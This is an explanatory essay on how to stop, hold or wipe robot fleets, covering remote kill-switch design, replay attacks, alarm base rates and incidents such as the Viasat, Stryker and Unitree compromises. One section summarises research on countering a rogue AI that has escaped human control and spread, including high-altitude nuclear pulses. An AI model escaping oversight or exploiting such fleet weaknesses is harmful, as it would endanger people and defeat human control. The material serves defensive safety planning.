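A pulse can also corrupt data or commands without crashing the computer. Savage and colleagues mention a case on an aircraft carrier's deck in which strong radar pulses made a fighter aircraft's missile respond as if someone had ordered it to fire. A robot's motor controller could similarly treat a false signal as an instruction to move.

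Permanent damage does not guarantee a safe stop either. Motor controllers with a heartbeat cut-off should stop the motors if the main computer fails, but the pulse may have damaged those controllers too. Even a spring-applied brake could stay released if a transistor in its circuit fails in a way that lets current through, as transistors often do. A walking robot whose balance computer fails will fall over, as it would after a power cut. Militaries have tested microwave weapons, which work on a similar principle at shorter range, against groups of drones. A drone that loses its electronics usually crashes, which may be acceptable over a battlefield but much less so over a street.

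Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, propose instead that a malfunctioning robot should above all avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe area and wait for repair. To do any of this, it needs working sensors, motors and software, and a pulse may disable some or all of them.

Hidden damage could cause accidents later. Savage and colleagues warn that a pulse can break a function that a machine rarely uses, and that people may not notice until they need it. They add that a complete breakdown can be better than subtle damage, because people at least know that something needs fixing. A robot's emergency-stop circuit is one such rarely used function, so after a pulse technicians would have to test it on every robot that still worked.

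### Using nuclear pulses against a rogue AI

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider pulses as a last resort against an AI system that has escaped human control. They consider shutting down such a system relatively straightforward technically if it runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether authorities or anyone else could do so if it has spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but do not estimate how well any of these would work.

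Vermeer (2025) made such an estimate in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity or the US government. The analysis covered only measures that could work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. These were exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage the electronics the AI depended on, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

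The number of weapons is the first obstacle. An explosion below about 100 kilometres can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the world's land, the calculation is:

150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

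The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next can produce a full pulse.

Even at full strength, the pulse might not destroy enough computers. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so a 1-centimetre wire that would pick up 500 volts outdoors would pick up about 50 volts inside. Data centres may be especially well shielded. Vermeer sees no practical way to settle the question without setting off a real pulse. Vermeer's doubts rest partly on EPRI's tests, so if EDTF's criticism is right, a pulse may do more damage than Vermeer expects. But it would then also do more damage to hospitals, telephones and water supplies.

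Because of this collateral damage, Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover while people were still without electricity or communications. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that the explosions were aimed at an AI, even though they would look like the start of a nuclear war.

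Vermeer concludes that high-altitude pulses may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better if authorities knew where the AI was running. Vermeer still keeps the pulses as an absolute last resort, especially if the AI has a strong physical presence, which presumably includes robots. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that shielded robots might survive. Robots with charged batteries could also keep working for hours after the grid fails.

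In *Import AI 436*, Clark (2025) used the paper to draw the bleaker conclusion that humanity could currently expect to lose a fight against a powerful rogue AI. Vermeer's evidence does not go that far. Vermeer calls the paper preliminary, and it examines only three options and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. It gives good reasons to doubt that a pulse would work, but it does not show that every other method would fail.

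### A small degausser around each disk

For a fleet with hard disks, the feasible option is to build a small degausser around each disk. A laptop-sized disk occupies about 10 by 7 by 1 centimetres, or 0.00007 cubic metres. Filling that space with 3 tesla takes:

E = 3² × 0.00007 ÷ (2 × 1.257 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 250 joules

For fifty robots, this comes to about 12,500 joules, less than 1/80,000 of the energy needed for the hall. If the coil fits closely around the disk, the field falls below the traditional pacemaker limit roughly 40 centimetres away.

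Unlike Georgia Tech's aircraft prototypes, these degaussers would have to work without an operator, and fifty of them provide fifty opportunities for failure. If each one works 99 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all fifty work is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

In about four emergencies out of ten, at least one disk would keep its data, so each robot would need to report to the owner whether its degausser had reached full strength. The risk of accidental erasure also grows with the number of robots. If each degausser has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a given year, the fleet has about a 5 per cent chance of losing at least one disk that year.

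In robots with flash memory, a secure chip that destroys an encryption key can replace the degausser. In both designs, each robot carries its own energy supply, and the owner only has to send it a command.

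## Sending a stop or wipe command to many robots remotely

If every robot has its own stopping circuit and a way to erase its data, one short message can stop or wipe them all, whether there are fifty in one hall or fifty thousand on several continents. But anyone who steals the owner's credentials or impersonates the owner can do the same.

### From the operator to the robot

A warehouse operator might want to stop fifty robots at once, or to wipe one that has been stolen. Either command must be authorised, signed, checked to make sure it is new, delivered, carried out and confirmed.

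For a stop, one person's authorisation should be enough. If each of two supervisors can respond within a minute 90 per cent of the time, the command goes out within that minute 99 per cent of the time when either can approve it, but only 81 per cent when both must. A wipe can usually wait a few minutes, so it can require two people's approval. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends that companies require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices through their management software. An intruder who controls the server that counts the approvals could skip this step, so it is safer if each robot checks for both approvals itself.

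The operator's system then signs the command digitally with a private key. Each robot checks the signature with a public key, which can't produce signatures. If the robots store only the public key, a thief who takes one apart finds nothing that would let him command the others. A simpler design gives the sender and all the robots the same secret key, so a thief who extracts it from one robot could command the whole fleet. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security audit of Unitree's four-legged Go2, found secret keys written into the software that connects the robot to Wi-Fi.

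A valid signature does not prove that a message is new. An attacker can record a genuine command and send it again later, which is called a replay attack. The Go2 audit found this weakness in the procedure for unlinking a robot from its owner's account, so an attacker could take ownership away. The usual remedy is to number the commands and have the robot reject any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The robot must keep that number in permanent storage, or it could accept old commands again after a restart. Each command must also identify its target, or a wipe meant for one stolen robot would work on every robot in the fleet.

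Commands can also carry an expiry time, but stops and wipes need different ones. A stop command should expire soon enough that it can't halt a robot days later. A command to wipe a stolen robot has to remain valid until the robot reconnects, because it may stay switched off for weeks. This is reasonably safe if the command names a single robot and works only once.

Repeating a command makes delivery more reliable. If the radio loses one message in ten at random and the system sends each command five times, a given robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing all five. Across fifty robots, the chance that at least one misses the command is about 1 in 2,000. But real losses tend to cluster, and a robot in a lift or behind a steel rack may miss every copy.

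The robot then carries out the command, stopping before it erases anything, and reports back. "Received", "stationary" and "wiped" should be separate reports, because a robot can receive a command and fail to carry it out. Each report also needs a signature, preferably from the secure chip, so that an intruder cannot fake it. A robot that wipes itself by destroying its encryption key must therefore keep a different key for signing. If no report arrives, the robot may have been wiped, run out of battery or be inside a metal container, and the owner should assume that its data still exist.

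### When the link is lost

A stop command fails if the robot does not receive it. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening to a motorised rubbish bin, one of two that hidden researchers steered around plazas in New York to see how people would react. In early testing, the robot went out of range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept carrying out the previous command. The researchers could not stop it through software because it was no longer receiving anything.

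Bu and colleagues put a watchdog on the motor controller, a timer that shuts down the motors if no command arrives for one second. This is a heartbeat design, so the operator's system has to keep sending commands, even when the robot should stay still. They also made the operators hold down a button to drive, so the robot stopped when they let go.

*AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to stop several robots with one button. The robots are one-fifth-scale self-driving cars that weigh almost 22 kilograms and can reach 90 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car has about 6,900 joules of kinetic energy, 11 times what a 70-kilogram humanoid releases when it falls over. A box beside the track broadcasts a "runstop" message five times a second, so a car at top speed covers 5 metres between messages. Every car in range obeys the message, although each runs its own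 software.

The runstop depends on the car's main computer, so Goldfain and colleagues added a relay with its own radio link to a handheld transmitter. The relay disconnects the throttle if the operator releases the transmitter, the signal fails or the car loses power. They acknowledge this is not a true emergency stop, because the steering, brake and drive motors stay powered. A full cut-off would have been too big and expensive for the vehicle and would have used too much power.

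The two designs fail in opposite ways:

| Situation | Robot that waits for a stop command | Robot that needs a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| The operator presses stop and the link works | Stops when the message arrives | Stops when the heartbeat's time limit runs out, or sooner if the operator also sends a stop |
| The robot goes out of range | Keeps moving | Stops |
| The network fails and nobody is in danger | Keeps working | Stops, along with the rest of the fleet |
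| Someone jams the radio | Nobody can stop it remotely | Stops |
| Someone replays old messages | An old stop command may halt it | An old "continue" signal may keep it moving |

As the last row shows, a heartbeat needs protection against replay at least as much as a stop command does. The heartbeat is generally safer for people nearby, provided the robot can stop without falling, but it causes more interruptions for the owner.

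The time limit determines how many. Suppose a robot receives five heartbeats a second, works eight hours a day and loses 5 per cent of its messages at random. It should receive 144,000 messages a day. If it stops after three missed messages in a row, or about 0.6 seconds, the expected number of false trips is:

144,000 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 17 per robot per day

With a limit of five missed messages, or one second, each robot has a false trip about once every three weeks, which is about two a day across a fleet of fifty. Raising the limit to seven, or 1.4 seconds, cuts this to about one every six months for the whole fleet, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.1 metres in that time, before it starts to brake.

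Longer outages affect every robot at once, and no sensible time limit is long enough to cover them. Owners can make them less common by sending the heartbeat from a transmitter on site, like the box beside the AutoRally track, rather than from a distant data centre. The robots then keep working if the internet connection fails, and somebody there can still stop them.

### Why a missing heartbeat rarely justifies a wipe

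A missing heartbeat signal is far more likely to be caused by a flat battery or a broken router than by theft. Suppose each robot loses its link for more than a minute 100 times a year, and thieves steal one robot in a hundred each year. There would then be 10,000 ordinary outages for every theft. If the robots wiped themselves after a minute without a link, almost every wipe would be unnecessary.

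Waiting longer before wiping a robot that has lost contact reduces false wipes, but not enough. If each robot loses contact for three days about once a year, perhaps during a holiday or a repair, there are still 100 false wipes for every theft. An attacker with a radio jammer could also erase the whole fleet without stealing any keys. If robots go into a hold instead of wiping themselves when they lose the heartbeat, the same mistakes result in some lost working time.

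A hold can also protect the data. After losing its heartbeat, the robot can stop and switch off its computer. The secure chip then keeps the encryption key locked until it receives a fresh, signed permission from the owner. A thief gets only encrypted data, much as after a cryptographic erase, but the owner can restore access if a broken router caused the lost heartbeat.

An automatic wipe may still make sense for a few robots. A military robot, for example, could be captured by people able to break into its secure chip, and copies of its mission data may already exist elsewhere. Even then, it would be better to require a second sign of capture, such as someone opening the casing.

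### How rocket engineers handle a lost signal

Rockets carry a flight termination system, which ends a flight by shutting off the engines or breaking the vehicle apart. A missing signal can lead to the rocket's destruction. American launch rules have long required the termination system to work independently of the rocket's other systems, so that a fault in the guidance computer cannot disable it. No single fault may stop it from working or set it off. Operators traditionally send one command to arm the system and another to fire it.

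The rules also ask for a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need this many firings in a row without a failure:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

They therefore rely heavily on analysis, component tests and duplication. Two independent chains that each work 97 per cent of the time meet the target together, because both fail in only 0.03² = 0.0009 of cases. This calculation doesn't hold if the chains share a battery or a piece of software. Similarly, a fleet owner's two commands may not be independent if both pass through the same server.

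Before a launch, analysts also work out how quickly a rocket that left its course could endanger people. If safety officers lose the rocket's tracking data for longer than that, they have to end the flight. Many newer rockets carry an autonomous system that applies preset rules to its own position data, so it can end the flight without a radio command.

The same reasoning gives a time limit for a robot's heartbeat. If the nearest unprotected person is 6 metres away and the robot needs 0.75 metres to brake from 1.5 metres per second, the longest acceptable silence is:

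(6 − 0.75) ÷ 1.5 = 3.5 seconds

This assumes that the person stands still, so a robot among moving people needs a shorter limit. Unlike a rocket under thrust, a robot on a warehouse floor can usually stop and wait, so it doesn't need to be destroyed.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled a fleet of home satellite modems on the American company Viasat's KA-SAT network by using the fleet's own management system. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network that manages the modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in their flash memory so that the modems could no longer connect.

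Most of the affected modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. Viasat says only that there were tens of thousands of them. If there were 30,000, the attackers disabled about 11 modems a second on average, too fast for an engineer to notice a pattern and intervene.

The damage was reversible in principle, since a factory reset could fully restore a modem. Some modems recovered through updates sent over the satellite link, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March because that was the quickest way to reconnect the remaining customers. A robot's owner should not count a shutdown as reversible merely because a technician with the right equipment could reverse it, since visiting fifty thousand robots could take months.

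The attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The turbines, in Germany, could no longer be controlled remotely but could keep running on their own controllers. If they had needed a regular heartbeat signal over the satellite link to keep running, the attackers would have stopped them without sending them a command.

### The wiping of Stryker's computers

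On 11 March 2026, attackers erased computers and phones across Stryker, an American medical technology company whose products include surgical robots. An unnamed source cited by Krebs on Security (2026) said the attackers appeared to have sent a remote-wipe command through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices. An Irish newspaper quoted an employee as saying that people who had work email on their personal phones lost the data on those too.

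Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malicious software. The company later said its investigators had found a malicious file, which the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The attackers could have used this file and still done the wiping through Intune. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that they used Intune against the company, and CISA responded to the attack with advice on securing this kind of management software.

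The number of devices wiped is less certain. Handala, a hacker group that the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, but it had an obvious reason to exaggerate. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* gives almost 80,000 devices. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. Lobo's figure covers only laptops, so it does not contradict TechRadar's.

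Even by the lowest figure, the damage was enough to stop ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations because custom-made implants arrived late. According to MassDevice (2026), Stryker told regulators on 9 April that its factories were fully operational again. The company still had a backlog of orders when it announced its second-quarter results. Its first-quarter sales growth fell to 2.6 per cent, from about 10 to 12 per cent in each quarter of the previous year.

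The attack did not affect Stryker's products. Its Mako robot, which surgeons use for hip, knee and shoulder operations, is not a connected device, so no remote command could reach it. This protects it from a malicious wipe, but it also means that only someone in the operating room can stop it, which is probably right for a robot that cuts bone.

### Remote-access flaws in Unitree's robots

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that Unitree's four-legged Go1 contained an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. AHA!, a security group that coordinated part of the disclosure, reports in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that the service gave complete control of the robot to Unitree and anyone else with the right key. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that, without logging in, outsiders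 could also see where the robots were and watch live video from those that were online. The researchers counted 1,919 robots on the remote-access network, according to ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media*.

Unitree cancelled the key within two days of the disclosure, although Makris and Finisterre had first warned the company of a suspected backdoor in December 2023. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service, because Unitree could issue a new key.

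In September 2025, the two researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on newer Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could then automatically find and take over others nearby. A central limit on commands would not slow this down, because the attack passes directly from robot to robot. The researchers' public demonstration only restarted the robot. A restart is harmless for a four-legged robot lying on the floor, but it could make a humanoid fall in the middle of a step.

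Unitree said on 29 September that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. Qu, Xu and Xiao's *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at a hacker congress later that year, describes a flaw in the company's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. In August 2026, another researcher disclosed two more ways to take full control of the robot's educational version (SC Media, *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, 2026). No fix had been publicly confirmed at that point.

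Other manufacturers may do better. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds stark differences between companies and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark. But researchers examine Unitree's robots more often because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of published flaws exaggerates the difference.

These were researchers' findings rather than attacks on working fleets, but they are relevant to whether an official kill switch adds to the danger. An intruder who fully controls a robot's main computer can already stop it or delete its files, so leaving out the official stop command would protect very little. But if a wipe command goes to a secure chip that the intruder could not otherwise reach, it gives the intruder a new way to cause permanent damage.

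Mayoral-Vilches, who found the G1's data transmissions, advises owners to put their Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. An isolated network also blocks stop commands from outside the building, which is another reason to keep the stop transmitter on site.

### The tractors from Melitopol

A remote lock worked well in the spring of 2022, after Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. In May, CNN reported that the troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership and sent some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The combine harvesters would not start there because someone had locked them remotely. People in Melitopol could also follow the journey through the machines' satellite positioning.

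CNN's account relied on an unnamed contact in the area. The contact said that the thieves had found advisers in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still make money from spare parts. The lock did not bring the harvesters back, but it prevented the thieves from using them, at least for a while. A mistake would also have been easy to correct. If the dealer had locked a customer's harvester by accident, it could have sent an unlock command and apologised.

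A wipe would have added little in this case, because the value was in the machinery rather than its data. Wiping is more useful for robots that carry sensitive recordings, but operators can lock those first too.

The tractors were also easy to lock remotely. They had a working connection, and a lock that takes effect at the next start does not interrupt a moving machine. A manufacturer that can lock stolen harvesters can also lock those its customers own, and so can an intruder in its systems. A lockout of even a few days during harvest could be very costly.

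### Limiting what one command can do

Owners can keep most of the benefit of a remote switch while making it less useful to an attacker. The cheapest measure is to use separate keys for stopping and wiping. Supervisors on every shift need the stop key at hand, which gives an attacker many chances to steal it, but the wipe key can stay in a safe. Someone who steals the stop key can interrupt work but not erase anything. Restarting needs its own permission, because a forged restart could set a robot moving while a technician is leaning over it.

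CISA also recommends limiting which actions each administrator can take and on which devices. The owner can also limit how many robots can be wiped in a given time. For example, a small, separate computer could hold the wipe key and sign at most two wipe commands an hour. In an attack as long as the 45 minutes in which most of Viasat's modems disappeared, the owner would lose the data on two robots rather than all fifty. The limit has to be built into the signing computer, because an intruder who controls the ordinary management software could change a setting there. If an army captured the whole fleet, two people could lift the limit in person at the signing computer.

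Limiting how many robots a command can reach makes less sense for stops than for wipes, since nobody should have to choose which robots to stop first. Dividing the fleet by building or work area, with a separate stop key for each, is better because one stolen key then cannot halt every site. Operators can also have a command that stops every robot, but with tighter control over who may send it.

A delay before erasure gives people time to notice a mistake. When a robot receives a wipe command, it locks itself immediately and its secure chip stops releasing the encryption key. The owner gets a warning through a separate channel, such as a phone call, and the chip destroys the key 24 hours later unless somebody cancels the command. Such a delay might have saved many of Stryker's laptops if the company had regained control of its management system within a day.

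The delay also gives a thief a day to attack the chip, so a military owner might choose a ten-minute delay. A thief could pause the countdown by removing the battery, so the chip must resume it when power returns and keep the key locked in the meantime.

The last safeguard lets people at the robot veto a wipe. A technician who sees the supposedly stolen robot in its usual place should be able to cancel the wipe before the delay runs out. A thief could also try to use the veto, so it should require a physical key or a code, and it should cancel only the erasure, leaving the robot locked until the owner releases it. The veto should not apply to a remote stop. Remote commands should not be able to override the red button on the robot.

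## Deciding whether to stop, hold or wipe when the robot's state is unclear

Operators often have to decide whether to stop or wipe a fleet before they know what is wrong. How much evidence they need depends on how rare real danger is and what the robot is doing when the alarm goes off.

### Ambiguous situations

If a force sensor in a robot's wrist suddenly reports a hard push, the robot may have hit somebody, a connector may have come loose, or someone may be feeding the robot false readings. *QUADFormer* (2024), a paper on detecting cyberattacks against drones, notes that occasional false data can look like ordinary sensor errors and evade detection systems.

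A lost link is just as ambiguous, and a hijacked robot may keep sending reassuring reports. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, adds the case where the owner withdraws the robot's permission to act, even though the robot may be working perfectly and its next movement may be safe.

The robot may also be partway through an action. In computing, an atomic operation happens either completely or not at all, and Gill-Lakhowal notes that physical actions are not atomic. A bank's computer can cancel a half-finished payment and restore the old balance, but a robot that has poured out half a pan of hot oil cannot undo the pouring. Freezing with the pan tilted may be worse than finishing.

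A shutdown can fail partway through. The arms may have locked while the wheels are still turning, or one computer may have destroyed its encryption key while another never received the command.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and that a robot is truly dangerous on one robot-day in 100,000. The fleet then has one dangerous robot-day about every 100 days. A detector raises the alarm on 99 per cent of dangerous robot-days, but also on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, the company gets:

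genuine alarms = 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.99999 × 0.001 ≈ 1

The chance that a given alarm is genuine is therefore:

0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 1) ≈ 1%

Most people would guess a figure much closer to 99 per cent, because they overlook how rare the danger is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this mistake with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

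Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expects that if few alarms were genuine, the security officer would quickly learn to ignore them all.

Even if the detector caught every dangerous robot, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. The company would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold to make half of the alarms genuine. The danger rate in this example is invented, and the owner of a new robot model has little data to estimate the real one. If danger were ten times as common, about 9 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

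### What each mistake costs

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a stop if stopping does little harm. The table gives illustrative values for harm in arbitrary units, where p is the chance that the robot is dangerous. Wiping here includes stopping the robot first.

| Action | Cost if the robot is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 1000p |
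| Hold | 5 | 20 | 5 + 15p |
| Wipe | 100 | 10 | 100 − 90p |

The figures are based on the assumption that the danger comes from a thief or an intruder, which is why a wipe does less harm than a hold if the danger is real. If the problem is a faulty joint, wiping the robot only adds to the damage.

After a single alarm, p is about 1 per cent. Continuing then costs 10, holding about 5 and wiping about 99, so the company should hold the robot even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Holding becomes cheaper than continuing when:

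1000p = 5 + 15p, so p ≈ 0.5%

Wiping becomes cheaper than holding when:

5 + 15p = 100 − 90p, so p ≈ 90%

If the harm from a dangerous robot were ten times as great, the threshold for stopping it would fall to 0.05 per cent. The threshold for wiping it would not change, because a held robot and a wiped robot are both standing still. The risk that a robot could kill someone is therefore a good reason to stop it early, but not to wipe it.

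The threshold for wiping depends on how sensitive the data is. If an army has captured the robot and may be able to read its storage, the loss from holding it might be 200 instead of 20. Wiping would then have the lower expected loss at probabilities above about 33 per cent.

Stopping is not always cheap. Suppose the robot is lifting a heavy crate and an abrupt stop could make it drop the load, so that stopping a harmless robot costs 200. The expected cost of a hold is then 200 − 180p, and the threshold for stopping rises:

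1000p = 200 − 180p, so p ≈ 17%

After a single alarm, stopping mid-lift would cost about 198, compared with 10 for continuing. But the robot could also finish the lift and then hold. If that takes ten seconds, and the danger is equally likely to strike at any time in the next hour, the delay adds:

1000p × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3p

At 1 per cent, finishing first and then holding comes to about 5.2 in total, barely more than an ordinary hold. But it is the wrong choice if the danger is immediate, for example if someone is standing under the crate.

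These thresholds are for automatic stops and for supervisors who see only an alarm on a screen. Someone standing next to the robot should just press the red emergency stop button. Under ISO 13850, that person doesn't have to weigh the consequences first, and seeing an arm swing at a colleague is much better evidence of danger than an alarm.

### Using a hold to find out more

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security. Responding to every alarm wastes resources because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Waiting is easier with a robot on hold because it isn't moving.

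Suppose a technician examines each held robot and finds a harmless explanation for 95 per cent of false alarms but also, by mistake, for 5 per cent of genuine ones. If the technician finds an explanation, the chance of danger falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the robot can go back to work. If the technician finds none, the chance rises to about 16 per cent, which is high enough to justify keeping the robot on hold and investigating further but still far below the threshold for a wipe.

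The technician needs evidence to make this decision. According to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), after a failure the system should provide data that the operator can use to confirm or rule out possible causes.

A robot can also collect some of the evidence itself. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) proposes software that keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack. If part of the robot's estimate of its own position looks wrong, the software raises that probability for every sensor that contributes to that part. When it remains unclear whether a sensor is under attack, the robot makes a test movement that would be safe whether or not the readings are genuine, and that should produce clearly different results in the two cases. The software stops using any sensor it classifies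 as compromised.

Andersson and Dán tested this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. It did significantly better than the existing methods they compared it with, especially during long attacks. But they assume that the attacker cannot change the robot's software or motor commands, so the method does not help against someone who has taken over the main computer. A test movement is also too dangerous if the robot may be pinning someone against a wall.

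Restarting a robot should require stronger evidence than leaving it running. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, describes a method with two thresholds. A human supervisor takes over when the estimated risk rises above the first. The robot gets control back only when the risk has fallen below the second and its proposed action agrees with the supervisor's. This prevents a robot near the limit from repeatedly stopping and starting.

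### Letting detectors vote

Since most alarms are false, an owner might add a second or third detector. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) describes how industrial plants combine them. A one-of-two arrangement shuts the system down when either of two detectors trips, a two-of-two arrangement when both trip, and a two-of-three arrangement when any two of the three trip.

Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of dangers, has a false trip on 0.1 per cent of harmless robot-days, and fails independently of the others. One of two misses a danger only if both detectors miss it, so its miss rate is 0.01² = 0.0001. Two of two has a false trip only if both detectors have one at the same time, so its false-trip rate is 0.001² = 0.000001. For two of three, the miss rate is:

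3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The table applies these rates to the fleet of 1,000 robots.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-trip rate | False trips in the fleet | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 0.01 | 0.001 | One a day | 1% |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.002 | Two a day | 0.5% |
| Two of two | 0.02 | 0.000001 | One in about three years | 91% |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | About one a year | 77% |

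Requiring two of two detectors to agree before a shutdown almost eliminates false trips, but it misses twice as many dangers as a single detector, because either detector can block the shutdown if it breaks. Kenexis warns that such a failure stays hidden until a danger occurs. Requiring two of three to agree is popular because it tolerates one faulty detector, whether that detector raises false alarms or misses dangers, but it is the most complex and expensive arrangement. Designers can apply the same logic to the parts that carry out a shutdown, such as the relays that cut the power.

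As with human approvals, one detector could be enough for a hold, but a wipe requires two. On these figures, the chance of danger after two alarms is 91 per cent, only just above the threshold for wiping.

If one detector raises the alarm and a second, working detector does not, the chance of danger is about 0.01 per cent, low enough to continue. A detector with a broken lens is also silent, so the second detector should pass a self-test before anyone relies on its silence.

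### When detectors fail together

Two cameras behind the same dirty cover can fail together, as can two sensors with the same power supply. Engineers measure this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect the others. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, suggests beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. The suggested figure for gas and fire detectors is 15 per cent.

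Their figures vary a lot between installations and cover only failures to act when needed. Applying them to false trips in robots is a guess, but it shows how much independence matters. With a beta factor of 15 per cent, the false-trip rate for two of two becomes:

0.15 × 0.001 + (0.85 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00015

This is about 150 times the rate for independent detectors. When both detectors raise the alarm, the chance of danger is now about 6 per cent instead of 91, so wiping robots on this evidence would be a mistake about 15 times out of 16.

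According to exida, a functional safety company, shared causes increase false trips in a two-of-two system but missed trips in a one-of-two system. In the example, they make the one-of-two system's miss rate 16 times as high. They also give the two-of-three system nearly six times as many missed dangers and 50 times as many false trips.

The remedy is to combine detectors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a camera and a pressure-sensitive floor mat. An opened casing and a position outside the site are better grounds for a wipe than two readings from the same positioning system.

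A vote among several AI models on whether a robot looks dangerous is probably weak evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. Neither study involved robots, but an owner should test models on recordings of real incidents before treating their agreement as independent evidence.

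### An exit for every phase of a task

Designers need to decide in advance how a robot should end each phase of a task early, because better detectors don't help a robot that is halfway through a lift. Gill-Lakhowal calls the approved results exit states. Some factories already have part of what they need in PackML, which ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015) presents as a common way to describe what automated machines are doing. PackML distinguishes, for example, between machines that are held, have stopped or have aborted their work. Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check whether their existing definitions cover every exit state they need.

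Some phases of a task are much riskier to interrupt than others. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* simulated emergency stops at thousands of moments while a G1 humanoid picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. Stopping was unsafe at about 28 per cent of evenly sampled moments. The risk was highest during picking up and putting down, and low during steady walking. In most of the unsafe cases, the robot kept its feet still but hit something as its arms moved into the stopping posture. A stop program that took the conveyor into account might avoid many of these collisions.

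The researchers also trained a neural network to recognise unsafe moments. In simulation, its most cautious setting caught 99.4 per cent of them but also flagged 38 per cent of safe moments. Its least cautious setting flagged only about 1 per cent of safe moments but missed 18 per cent of unsafe ones. They argue that catching more than 99 per cent would satisfy SIL 2, a demanding industrial safety level. In the test on the real robot, however, the network caught 94 per cent of unsafe moments and flagged 30 per cent of safe ones.

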